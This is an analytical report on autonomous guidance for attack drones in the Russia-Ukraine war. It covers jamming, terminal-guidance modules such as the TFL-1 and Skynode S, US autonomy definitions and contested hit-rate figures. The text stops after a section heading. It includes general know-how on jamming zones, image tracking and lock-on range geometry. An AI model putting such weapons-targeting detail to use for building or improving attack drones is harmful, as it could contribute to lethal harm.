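# Onboard autonomy of attack drones in the Russia-Ukraine war and the computing it requires

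## Drones, jamming and onboard computers

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, small unmanned aircraft have taken over much of the work that artillery used to do. A November 2025 survey by the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that drones now engage 80 to 85 percent of frontline targets. Most of these drones depend on a radio link to a human pilot, and each army works hard to disrupt the other's links. One answer is to add a small onboard computer so that the drone can continue by itself when the link fails. Manufacturers and journalists tend to call the result an "AI drone", whether it can only keep a tank in the middle of the camera's picture or can search for its own targets.

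### Three classes of attack drone

The first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter that streams live video from its nose camera to a pilot's headset. In 2022 soldiers and volunteers adapted commercial racing drones to carry munitions, and FPV drones remain cheap, agile and hard to fly. Most carry an explosive charge and are destroyed in the attack. Early models had 7-inch propellers, but models with 9- and 10-inch propellers now dominate because they lift more and fly farther, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Ukrainian pilots can reach practically any target within 10 km of the front line, and the more valuable ones beyond that distance.

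The online law and policy journal Just Security prices an FPV drone at $300 to $400, and Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* estimates about $400. Vector's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026) gives a wider range for a 10-inch model, 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias (roughly $240 to $830 at 42 hryvnias to the dollar), depending on the equipment the buyer wants on board.

According to Just Security, Ukraine built perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025. Defence Minister Denys Shmyhal also gave 3 million as the number delivered to the army, Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025) reported. The Warsaw think tank OSW (2025) had expected a lower figure of more than 2 million. Larger figures usually refer to what factories could make with enough funding. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's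 *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* does not distinguish capacity from output, and neither does President Zelensky in the remark it quotes. The official plan for 2026 is lower, at 7 million drones of every kind, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff, quoted by RBC-Ukraine (2026), says that Moscow plans more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before.

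Fixed-wing attack drones have wings like an aeroplane, so they can fly much farther on the same battery. The Kyiv School of Economics puts their working range between 20–40 km and 150–200 km behind the front. Many are loitering munitions, which circle over an area until the operator finds a target and then dive into it. Examples include Ukraine's RAM-2X, the American Switchblade 600 and Russia's Lancet. A typical warhead weighs 1.5 to 6 kg. According to the school's survey, more than ten Ukrainian models were in use by mid-2025. The survey gives no price or production total for the class.

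Long-range drones fly 300 to 2,000 km with warheads of 8 to 250 kg, mostly against fixed targets such as refineries, depots and airfields. Russia's main long-range drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Fire Point builds 100 attack drones every day, all day* reports a price from $50,000 and an output of about 5,000 a month at the Yelabuga factory. The Kyiv School of Economics says the cost could be as high as $200,000. It also estimates that Ukraine can build more than 33,000 long-range drones a year. One Ukrainian company, Fire Point, would exceed that figure by itself at its reported rate of 100 FP-1 drones a day, so either the national estimate is out of date or the company doesn't reach that rate every day.

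### How a drone loses its link

A jammer is a radio transmitter that broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses, strongly enough that the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. Jamming can break either of an FPV drone's two radio links, one for control and one for video. It can also block the satellite signals that some drones use to navigate.

The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone. Its receiver is on the aircraft, so the link is weakest when the drone is far from the pilot and close to a jammer, as it is near a defended target. The video link sends pictures back to a receiver beside the pilot, where a jammer has to overpower the signal from the drone's small transmitter. If the jamming succeeds, the drone still responds to commands, but the pilot sees only static or a frozen picture and can't tell where the drone is going. Satellite navigation signals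 come from some 20,000 km up and arrive very faint, so they are easy to jam and easy to spoof, which means imitating them to give the drone a false position. An FPV pilot who steers by eye can fly without satellite navigation, but a long-range drone needs another way to determine its position. Special antennas can filter out some false signals, though the Kyiv School of Economics notes that strong interference defeats them too, and that the motion sensors on ordinary drones can bring a drone home but are not accurate enough to hit a target.

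CSIS describes two Russian jamming methods. Portable jammers protect a zone of roughly 200 to 300 m around a valuable vehicle or position. Larger equipment with its own generators covers much wider areas, including a belt about 60 km deep along the border that long-range drones have to cross. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, acknowledged that Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

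The two jamming methods call for different remedies. When jamming covers only the area around a target, a pilot can mark the target from outside that area and let the onboard computer fly the rest of the way. This doesn't help a drone that loses its link soon after launch, and one Ukrainian manufacturer's chief executive complained in 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than beside the targets. Pilots also switch frequencies, and both armies have turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which have no radio link to jam.

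Even with no jammer anywhere near, an FPV pilot often loses the picture in the last moments. The frequencies in use travel more or less in straight lines, and an attacking drone has to come down. Suppose that the pilot's aerial stands 4 m high and the target is a truck 10 km away, parked behind a row of 15 m trees. Once the drone sinks to about treetop height, the trees stand between it and the aerial. The curve of the Earth matters less at this distance. A standard approximation for the radio horizon over smooth ground is

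d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

with d in kilometres and the two heights in metres. An aerial at 4 m and a drone at 1 m could still reach each other at about 12 km on a perfectly flat plain. Slopes, woods and buildings do most of the damage, and a second drone that relays the signal from higher up helps when one is available.

CSIS also lists lags of two to three seconds among pilots' complaints. A truck at 40 km/h moves more than 20 m in two seconds. Such a lag seems long for analogue video, which normally reaches the headset in a small fraction of a second, but even a short lag makes a moving target harder to hit. Weather, nerves and lack of practice add to these difficulties, and operators told CSIS that most FPV missions fail.

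### Navigation, target recognition and terminal guidance

The onboard computer is a small processor board, separate from the flight controller that keeps the drone level. In Ukraine it often comes as a module smaller than a bar of soap, containing a chip, its software and sometimes a camera. It can do three different jobs.

Visual navigation uses camera images to work out where a drone is and how to reach its destination. The software can track how ground features shift between frames and add up the movement, but small errors accumulate with distance. It can also compare the camera view with stored satellite images, which corrects the drift as long as the ground is visible and still looks as it does in the images. CSIS reports that some Ukrainian long-range drones use satellite image matching on routes of more than 1,000 waypoints.

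Target recognition software finds objects in an image and classifies them, for example as tanks, trucks or people. It does not carry out an attack by itself. The same software can sort reconnaissance video on a server, or draw boxes around objects on a pilot's screen while the pilot does everything else.

Terminal guidance steers the drone over the last few hundred metres to a target that a human has already marked. In its simplest form, the software stores a patch of the image and keeps that patch centred as it grows larger during the approach. The software does not need to identify the object or locate the drone on a map, although Ukrainian soldiers call this function "last-mile navigation" and CSIS lists it under that heading.

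Much of the disagreement about how far the technology has come stems from different definitions of "AI". The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) uses the term mainly for software that identifies and chooses targets by itself, and classes most terminal guidance as machine learning. It found that neither side had used combined AI and machine-learning drones at scale by early June 2025. CSIS counts terminal guidance as partial AI and describes it as already in frontline use.

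### Who chooses the target

The most widely used definitions of autonomy in weapons come from the US Department of Defense. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on the subject, classifies systems by whether a human or the system selects the target, largely regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

A remotely piloted drone is the least autonomous kind, as a human aims and steers it all the way to the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive expressly puts terminal guidance in this class, so a drone that flies its last 500 m alone towards a truck the pilot marked is semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." This class includes systems that a person supervises and can stop, provided they would strike if the person did nothing. Supervised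 or not, these drones are self-targeting, meaning that nobody approves the particular target before the strike.

Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, and the weapon stays semi-autonomous. Selecting only a type of target is not enough, so a drone sent to hit any tank in a given square of the map is autonomous, even though a human chose the square and the type. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, describes a harder case in which a swarm is sent after one tank formation, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time it arrives. The directive's 2023 text leaves open whether the swarm may then pursue them individually.

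The same article argues that a weapon's class depends on how an army uses it as well as on what it can do. The Altius drone, made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A drone is therefore hard to classify from the outside, since the hardware may be identical whether or not an operator makes that decision.

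The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law has its own five-level scale of autonomy: terminal guidance, automatic bombing, target selection, navigation and full autonomy. Only the third level transfers the choice of target to the drone. Navigation ranks higher, but a drone that can cross a province without satellite navigation is still semi-autonomous under the American definition if a pilot has to mark its target.

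CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system" in law or policy. Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned", so a new drone that Kyiv announces as autonomous may be remotely controlled by a pilot for its whole flight.

The American wording may also change soon. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned that the update could weaken testing and human judgement. The directive has never banned autonomous weapons, though people often think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the original 2012 version neither prohibited these weapons nor required a "human in the loop".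 It required a demanding senior review before anyone built one, with some exemptions.

### Training, inference, FLOP and TOPS

Recognition software learns its classes from examples. During training, a computer on the ground runs the model on a large set of labelled images and adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers match the labels. Using the finished model is called inference, and it is the only one of the two steps that the drone performs in flight.

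A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 3.7 × 2.4. A person doing one per second on a pocket calculator would need nearly 32,000 years to do a trillion. Most legal compute thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

A chip's speed is often given in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, a peak that the chip rarely reaches in use. The figure usually refers to simple whole-number operations, so it does not convert neatly into FLOP. For example, a model that needs 10 billion operations per image, with a camera delivering 30 images a second, uses 0.3 trillion operations a second, less than a tenth of the rated speed of a 4-TOPS chip. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips.

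### Where the evidence comes from

Manufacturers know their software best, but Just Security warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. CSIS, drawing on interviews with officers and manufacturers, reports that drones recognise targets at an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War called the technology "raw" after almost two years of testing such drones, and said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m. Better cameras on larger aircraft may explain some of the gap. The manufacturer's assessment still deserves more weight than advertising because it goes against the industry's commercial interest.

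Governments and their intelligence agencies are trying to win the war, which can influence what they publish. Ukrainian military intelligence is hard to replace as a source because it takes captured Russian drones apart and publishes what it finds. But Kyiv also wants tighter sanctions and more aid, and reports of frightening drones full of Western chips support the case for both. The Ukrainian security council's claim that FPV drones cause 60 percent of Russian losses may be right, but it also serves Ukraine's interests.

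Wreckage is better evidence of a drone's hardware than of its behaviour. Investigators can identify the processor from a circuit board, but they cannot tell from it whether a person approved the target. The software may be unreadable, since Ukrainian firms encrypt theirs to stop Russia from copying it. Recovered wreckage also comes disproportionately from drones that failed, because a drone that works as intended destroys most of itself.

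Soldiers can see whether a drone hits its target, but usually cannot tell whether the pilot marked the target or the drone picked it. A pilot whose screen goes blank may never learn whether the software or the radio failed. Units also choose which videos to release, usually of hits. One exception, from January 2024, shows a Russian Lancet-3 locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris.

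Think tanks compare these accounts, but they draw on many of the same interviews, so three reports that agree may all rely on one company's sales pitch. Some also advocate policies, as the Kyiv School of Economics survey does in recommending that the United States build drones jointly with Ukraine. Think tanks' findings also go out of date quickly. The Institute for the Study of War's assessment dates from June 2025. More than a year later, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that both countries had deployed semi-autonomous drones in combat, but that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. McAuliffe added that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating within a few years.

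## TFL-1: steering the last 500 metres without a pilot

The TFL-1 is a terminal guidance module for FPV drones, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. It performs only the lowest of the five levels on the company's autonomy scale. The module consists of a camera and a small computer board, which fit where an FPV drone's front camera normally sits. Drone factories buy it for their own models, and The Fourth Law also sells a complete drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1.

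### From the pilot's mark to the impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (October 2026) describes a test flight in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot with the call sign Professor manually flew a drone carrying no explosive while an employee drove a car along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car on the video monitor, and a red flash showed that the software had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the moving car.

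Until the red flash, a person flew the drone like an ordinary FPV, found the car, decided that it was the target and brought the drone close enough to mark it. In an earlier demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped one switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck, and the onboard computer took over the steering.

The pilot can still intervene while the radio link holds. At a 2025 test visited by a reporter from the news site WhoWhatWhy, the operator took back control just before impact to save the target, an old Lada covered in metal nets, for the next run. In combat the link may fail seconds after the lock. The drone then continues towards whatever the software is following, and the pilot can't abort the attack. The pilot's screen goes blank, so the crew needs a second drone overhead to find out what happened.

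A longer lock-on range gives the pilot more time to lock on before jamming disrupts the picture. If a portable jammer covers 200 to 300 m around a vehicle, a pilot who can lock on from 500 m has 200 to 300 m of flight with a clear picture in which to do it, or 8 to 12 seconds at 90 km/h. A pilot who can lock on only from 300 m may have no time at all.

The TFL-1 has a cruise mode for jammers at the front line, which cut the link long before the drone reaches its target, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. CSIS describes a similar function on a rival module, the VGI-9, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot must then regain the video feed and find the target as usual.

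Terminal guidance also helps at long range, where the ground may block the signal. A pilot in Ukraine's 58th Brigade, call sign Mex, told Reuters about a strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away (*Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge*, 2025). Mex said that without the additional guidance, "we simply could not hit it."

### Following a patch of image

The software that follows the target is called a tracker. It starts with the patch of the image that the pilot marked. In the next frame, it searches the surrounding area for the most similar patch and moves the mark there, repeating this many times a second. A simple tracker needs no examples of tanks or trucks to do this, and it will follow any other object the pilot marks, such as a haystack, equally well.

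A recognition network can find a truck in an image without processing the previous one, but if the image contains three trucks, the network alone cannot determine which one the pilot marked. A tracker follows one particular object from image to image without classifying it.

Trackers fail mainly by drifting off the target or jumping to another object. Drift begins because the target's appearance changes during the approach. Between 500 m and 50 m a vehicle becomes ten times as wide in the picture, and its angle and lighting change too, so the tracker must keep updating its stored image patch. Each update can include a little of the road or grass beside the vehicle, and after enough updates the mark may rest on the road. A jump can happen when a vehicle passes behind a tree or close to something similar, and the best match in the next frame is the wrong object. A jump would explain the Lancet-3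 that locked onto an armoured vehicle and hit a pile of debris, although video cannot prove the cause.

According to CSIS, the TFL-1 uses one algorithm to track the target's movement, another to handle the flight, and a separate neural network to keep redrawing the target's outline. Redrawing the outline should reduce drift because it separates the vehicle from the background again. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, Velhan's summary of reporting by Le Monde, lists three modes: green for manual tracking, red for AI targeting, and blue, which adds an enhanced neural network for armoured targets. The head of the company's test team told NPR that the network learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects.

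Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that trees can confuse the AI targeting on the unit's drones and that the software sometimes mistakes glints from puddles for vehicles. Operators therefore double-check automatic locks. Volkov did not attribute these errors to the TFL-1 in particular, but any system that relies on camera images faces the same difficulties.

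Test fields have few such distractions. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a half-hour trial of a competing module, the Underdog from NORDA Dynamics, in which a drone repeatedly closed in on a black SUV whatever the driver did. The reporter noted that this was much easier than war, because the trial took place in daylight and at low speeds, with no branches or power lines in the way and no other traffic that the drone could lock onto by mistake. The lone car that NPR described on a dirt road was similarly easy to track.

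### Why steering needs little computing

Once the tracker has found the target in the image, the target's position there gives the direction to fly. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, a target 32 pixels to the right of centre lies about 6 degrees to the right. The onboard computer converts that offset into a correction, and the flight controller, which every FPV drone already has, works out how fast each motor should turn. These steps take very little arithmetic per frame.

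The tracker needs more computing, but still not much. Suppose the stored patch measures 32 by 32 pixels and the software compares it with 1,600 positions in each new frame. That takes about 1.6 million pixel comparisons per frame, or roughly 50 million a second at 30 frames a second. A recognition network that uses 300 billion operations a second needs about 6,000 times as many. Real trackers are more elaborate, but the neural network probably still accounts for most of the computing on such a drone. Azhnyuk told NPR that the drones are "just sort of calculators", which is a fair description of the steering.

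Steering the drone to its target takes little computing, but it is not easy to get right. A quadcopter has to tilt to accelerate, and a camera fixed to its frame tilts with it, so even a stationary target moves in the picture. CSIS notes that a vehicle crossing the drone's path is harder to hit than one driving away, because the drone must keep correcting sideways.

Targets in the air are harder still. Anisimova's *Ukrainian company TFL launches mass production of FPV drone targeting system TFL-1* (2025) reports Azhnyuk's explanation that the main difficulty is not finding a Shahed against the sky but maintaining control, given the speeds, the thin air and strong winds at altitude, and the turbulence behind the Shahed. Five months later, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian companies unveil camera with auto-targeting module against Shahed attack drones* (2025) reported that a new thermal camera,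 the Kurbas-640a, already detected drones reliably, but its developers were still working on automatic guidance.

### Two pixels at 500 metres

The camera limits how far away the software can lock on. The width of an object in the picture is

p = (W / 2) × s / (d × tan(θ / 2))

where p is the object's width in pixels, W the width of the image in pixels, θ the camera's angle of view, s the real width of the object and d its distance. For an image 640 pixels wide, a 90-degree view and a vehicle 3 m wide at 500 m, this gives 320 × 3 / 500, or 1.9 pixels.

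Two pixels may show that something is there, but not whether it is a truck, a tractor or a decoy, and they give a tracker almost no pattern to match. The drone's movement makes this worse, since a tilt of one degree shifts the middle of the picture by more than five pixels, nearly three times the width of the vehicle. A faster chip could run a better network on this image but could not restore detail the camera never recorded. Digital zoom only enlarges the same two pixels on the pilot's screen.

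A narrower lens or a sensor with more pixels does help:

| Distance to a 3 m wide vehicle | 640 pixels, 90° view | 640 pixels, 30° view | 1,280 pixels, 30° view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 1.0 pixels | 3.6 pixels | 7.2 pixels |
| 500 m | 1.9 pixels | 7.2 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 200 m | 4.8 pixels | 18 pixels | 36 pixels |
| 100 m | 9.6 pixels | 36 pixels | 72 pixels |

With a 30-degree view, the pilot sees much less of the surroundings, which makes flying and searching harder, and the same one-degree tilt now moves the picture by about 21 pixels. A camera with more pixels is more expensive and produces more data to process in each frame, so the chip matters again.

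The quality of the video link can limit the lock range as much as the camera does, because the pilot has to see the target to mark it. The onboard computer takes its images straight from the camera, but the pilot usually gets analogue video by radio. CSIS notes that analogue video remains common because it is cheap and reliable, despite its poor resolution. The software may therefore have enough detail to hold a target that the pilot can barely make out.

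Published lock ranges have grown quickly. A soldier who took part in a TFL-1 trial told Le Monde that the module could track a moving target from 400 m, and the company's usual figure in 2025 was 500 m. In July 2026 the drone news site DroneXL reported a lock range of up to 1,000 m on vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. NORDA Dynamics increased its lock range from 400 m to 2,000 m by the fifth version of its software, according to The New York Times.

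With the wide lens in the example, a vehicle at 1,000 m is one pixel across. The longer ranges therefore imply a better camera, a narrower lens, or a lock on a larger patch that includes the road and perhaps a cloud of dust, all of which are plausible. A maximum lock range is weak evidence of what the pilot can identify at that distance. A pilot who marks a speck from 1,000 m is relying on a reconnaissance crew to have identified it.

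### Prices, versions and users

CSIS and Velhan both price the module at $50 to $100. In July 2025 the company said the module added 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone (Litnarovych, *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*). Two months later Azhnyuk put the increase at 10 percent. On a $400 drone, $50 to $100 is 12.5 to 25 percent, so an increase of only 10 percent requires a more expensive drone or a module priced below $50.

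The Lupynis-10-TFL-1 can carry 1 kg up to 30 km, or 3.5 kg over a shorter distance. A night version with a thermal camera, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1-T, costs 48,000 hryvnias (about $1,140) on the government's Brave1 marketplace, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. The Vyriy-10-TFL-1, a drone from the large manufacturer Vyriy with the same guidance module, cost $448 when Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* reported its launch in September 2025. The thermal camera probably explains much of the difference.

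The Kolibri 10 Advance, a 2026 drone that combines the module with an airframe from TAF Industries, has the 1,000 m lock. DroneXL found two figures for the drone's range. One Ukrainian outlet gave more than 40 km, while the companies' specifications gave 15 to 30 km depending on the warhead. The higher figure may be for a drone carrying little or no load. Ukrainian units can order the Kolibri through the state's procurement system.

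The 58th Brigade has flown drones with the TFL-1 since March 2025. By November of that year about 20 brigades had it, and NPR reported in October 2026 that dozens of units used the Lupynis. DroneXL cites a report that Ukrainian factories make tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month. Ukraine made about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, an average of 250,000 a month, so this would be a substantial minority of its output. In September 2025, Azhnyuk predicted that most drones at the front would have similar guidance within six to nine months. In December 2025, The New York Times found drones under full human control "far more abundant", although other companies also deliver guidance computers by the tens of thousands.

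Estimates of how much training pilots need vary widely. UAS Vision repeats a claim that a new operator can learn the TFL-1 in about ten seconds, though that may only be enough to learn how to use the switch. CSIS gives 30 minutes to a day for autonomous functions in general. The chief engineer of General Cherry, a drone maker that uses the VGI-9, said guidance requires additional skills that not all pilots have.

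### What the hit rates count

A hit rate depends on which flights are counted. In Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*, Robert Brovdi, then commander of the drone regiment Madiar's Birds, said that 20 to 40 percent of FPV drones succeed on either side. He attributed the failures to causes including faulty electronics, charges that explode on the way or not at all, jamming, and soldiers shooting drones down. Terminal guidance can help against jamming but can't prevent a charge from failing.

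Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones and 80 get close enough to lock on. The software brings 90 percent of those to the target, and 90 percent of the charges then explode, so about 65 of the 100 launches end in a successful strike. A manufacturer could truthfully report a 90 percent success rate for its guidance, and the unit a 65 percent success rate for its launches.

In the best-known trial of the TFL-1, a front-line unit tried the module after a demonstration, and all of the first ten launches hit their targets, including some in places the radio signal could not reach, according to Velhan's summary of Le Monde. The unit ordered 30 more. Ten launches is a small sample, but a module that hits 75 percent of the time would produce ten hits in a row only about once in 18 such trials, so the true rate under those conditions was probably high. The conditions themselves are much less clear,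 and nobody seems to have flown ten unguided drones at the same targets for comparison.

Combat results were lower. The 412th Nemesis Brigade bought 100 modules, and one of its pilots, call sign Jazz, said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. If the count was exactly 10 of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 27 to 73 percent. The pilots were new to the module, and their results may have improved later. This is still the most informative public figure for the TFL-1, because it comes from a customer using the module in combat and includes the failures.

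The Fourth Law reports its own results as multiples. In July 2025 it claimed that the module made missions two to five times as successful, and in September it claimed two to four times. Neither announcement gave the number of flights. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, commander of the 58th Brigade, called the TFL-1 "a truly effective system" in Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone*, also without figures. Azhnyuk told WhoWhatWhy that only about 10 percent of human-controlled attack drones hit their targets. Multiplying that baseline by two to five gives 20 to 50 percent, and the top of that range agrees with the result from Nemesis.

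Estimates of the hit rate without automatic homing vary. In Militarnyi's *Ukraine creates self-homing FPV drones*, the co-owner of a rival developer, AirUnit, also estimated 10 percent, and hoped to exceed 20 percent with automatic homing. Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine VISION* (2024), a feature sponsored by a defence company, put the rate at about 20 percent. A Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor in July 2024 said that most units hit 30 to 50 percent of their targets, and new pilots as few as 10 percent. Sources told CSIS that the rate was 10 to 15 percent for most missions and 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled operators. Companies that sell guidance have a reason to prefer low baselines, but some of the soldiers' estimates are just as low.

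The choice of baseline changes the result more than any plausible improvement in the software would:

| Success rate without guidance | Gain if guided drones succeed 50% of the time | Gain if guided drones succeed 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% (CSIS, drones without guidance) | 2.5 to 5 times | 3.8 to 7.5 times |
| 20–40% (Brovdi, both armies) | 1.3 to 2.5 times | 1.9 to 3.8 times |
| 30–50% (CSIS, highly skilled pilots) | 1 to 1.7 times | 1.5 to 2.5 times |

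The module may help a novice a lot and an expert hardly at all. Consistent with this, an officer of the Khartiia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The difference in benefit also suggests that an army short of experienced pilots should value the module more than its best pilots do.

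The most widely quoted figure comes from CSIS, which reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. CSIS says that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but it doesn't report how many launches they were based on. Some of the interviewees worked for companies that sell such systems. CSIS also says that strikes become three to four times as likely to succeed, but this holds only if the initial rate was 20 percent. If it was 10 percent, the improvement would be at least sevenfold.

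Experience with AI-guided drones was also limited at the time. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, could identify only 10,000 drones with AI guidance among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine ordered in 2024, but cautioned that the true number might be much higher. In July 2024, before most of those drones can have flown, the official who gave the baseline of 30 to 50 percent predicted that AI-operated FPV drones could reach about 80 percent. The later interviewees may have confirmed that forecast from experience or just repeated it.

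The sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, an attack drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, claims a similar direct-hit rate of over 70 percent, as DroneXL (2026) reported. Such a rate can depend heavily on what counts as a hit. The New York Times described a Bumblebee attack on a suspected Russian drone team in a warehouse, after jamming had defeated two ordinary drones. The Bumblebee lost its link too, but continued and exploded against an outer wall. The guidance had clearly worked, but nobody knew whether the explosion had harmed anyone inside. CSIS writes that operators expect guided drones to land within a "reasonable impact radius", which for a tank means hitting it somewhere, not necessarily where the armour is thin.

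The most sceptical account from inside the industry appeared two months after the CSIS paper, in Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko's *Robot war is delayed*. The manufacturer who called the technology "raw" said that it gave mediocre results for almost everyone, but did not give a hit rate. According to the manufacturer, guidance worked normally on fixed-wing drones. On quadcopters, the cameras were poor, crews often could not get close enough to lock on, and the software did not work well on moving targets.

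Others in the article partly agreed. Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, also named camera quality as a weakness, but said that the guidance already worked at the front and that the state was buying it. One anonymous drone operator thought machine vision was weak against jamming, since a jammed drone may never reach the target area, but found it valuable when hills or distance cut the link. The makers of the VGI-9 said that more than 40 Ukrainian teams were developing guidance systems, and that many of these competitors had hurt the technology's reputation by showing soldiers products that were not ready.

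That last explanation is self-serving but probably contains some truth, and it would help reconcile "raw" with ten hits out of ten. The manufacturer was judging the whole market over two years, including the difficulty of reaching the target area, while the trial with ten hits tested one of the better products. The complaint about moving targets is the most outdated, as both the TFL-1 and the Underdog have since followed moving cars in front of reporters, if only on easy ground. The complaint about cameras was valid for the wide-angle cameras common on FPV drones, and better software alone will not fix that problem.

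No independent count of TFL-1 launches and hits from 2026 appears to be public. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) simulates campaigns with a probabilistic model, which can estimate how many drones an army would need at a given hit rate but cannot establish that rate. Axe wrote in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (July 2026) that terminal guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned an FPV volunteer in early 2025. DroneXL, which follows the company closely, still described the two-to-four-fold improvement as a manufacturer's claim rather than independent test data.

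Continued orders from front-line units are indirect evidence that the module is worth its price of less than $100. A small gain in accuracy would cover that price. If an unguided $400 drone hits 20 percent of the time, a $500 guided one costs the same per hit at 25 percent. The orders are weaker evidence than they would otherwise be, though, because Ukraine rewards units for confirmed strikes with points they can spend on equipment, and units flying the Vyriy-10-TFL-1 were to earn extra points. The same scheme gives the Ukrainian state a large record of successful strikes, but to calculate a hit rate it would also need to know about misses, for which units earn nothing.

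## Skynode S: guidance computers delivered by the tens of thousands

The Skynode S does the same basic job as the TFL-1, steering a drone into a target that a pilot has marked, even if the radio link fails on the way. It costs far more, and Western governments have bought it for Ukraine in two large orders. Its maker, Auterion, is a software company with offices in Arlington, Virginia, and Munich.

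### From a few thousand kits to 50,000 drones

In July 2025, Auterion (2025) announced a $50 million Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 "strike kits" built around its Skynode computers. Chief executive Lorenz Meier said the company had already shipped thousands and the new order increased its support more than tenfold, so the earlier shipments can't have been much more than 3,000. The announcement said only that shipments would start in 2025, but Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Meier expected to deliver all of them by the end of that year.

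In *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine's Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems*, Khomenko (2025) wrote that the modules would mainly help intercept long-range drones, and calculated that they could bring down 23,000 to 26,000 of them. Auterion's announcement doesn't mention interception, and the calculation assumes that every module is installed on an interceptor that finds a target.

The second order was for complete drones. In July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 of Skyfall's Shrike FPV drones, each with a Skynode S on board. Auterion says only that a European NATO country is paying. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who named Germany, as did an unnamed source quoted by Reuters. The German defence ministry did not respond when Breaking Defense asked (*Auterion,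 Ukrainian drone-maker Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPVs*, 2026), so German funding is very likely but not officially confirmed.

Breaking Defense reports that Auterion had already delivered about 40,000 units and calls the new order "more than double" that, but 50,000 is only 25% more. The company may have meant the running total, which the order would bring to 90,000. Meier writes in *50,000 Drones. A new Era for Auterion and the whole Western industry* that Auterion will help deliver 100,000 drones to Ukraine "this year", including the 33,000 Pentagon kits. If those kits arrived by the end of 2025 as planned, the figure for 2026 alone is closer to 67,000.

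Skyfall credits the Shrike with hits on a Mi-8 helicopter, armoured vehicles and artillery. But Ukrainian units were flying Shrikes in combat before this order, and the list does not show which drones carried a Skynode. Auterion's announcements of the two orders give no hit rate.

### A 38-gram board rated at 2.3 TOPS

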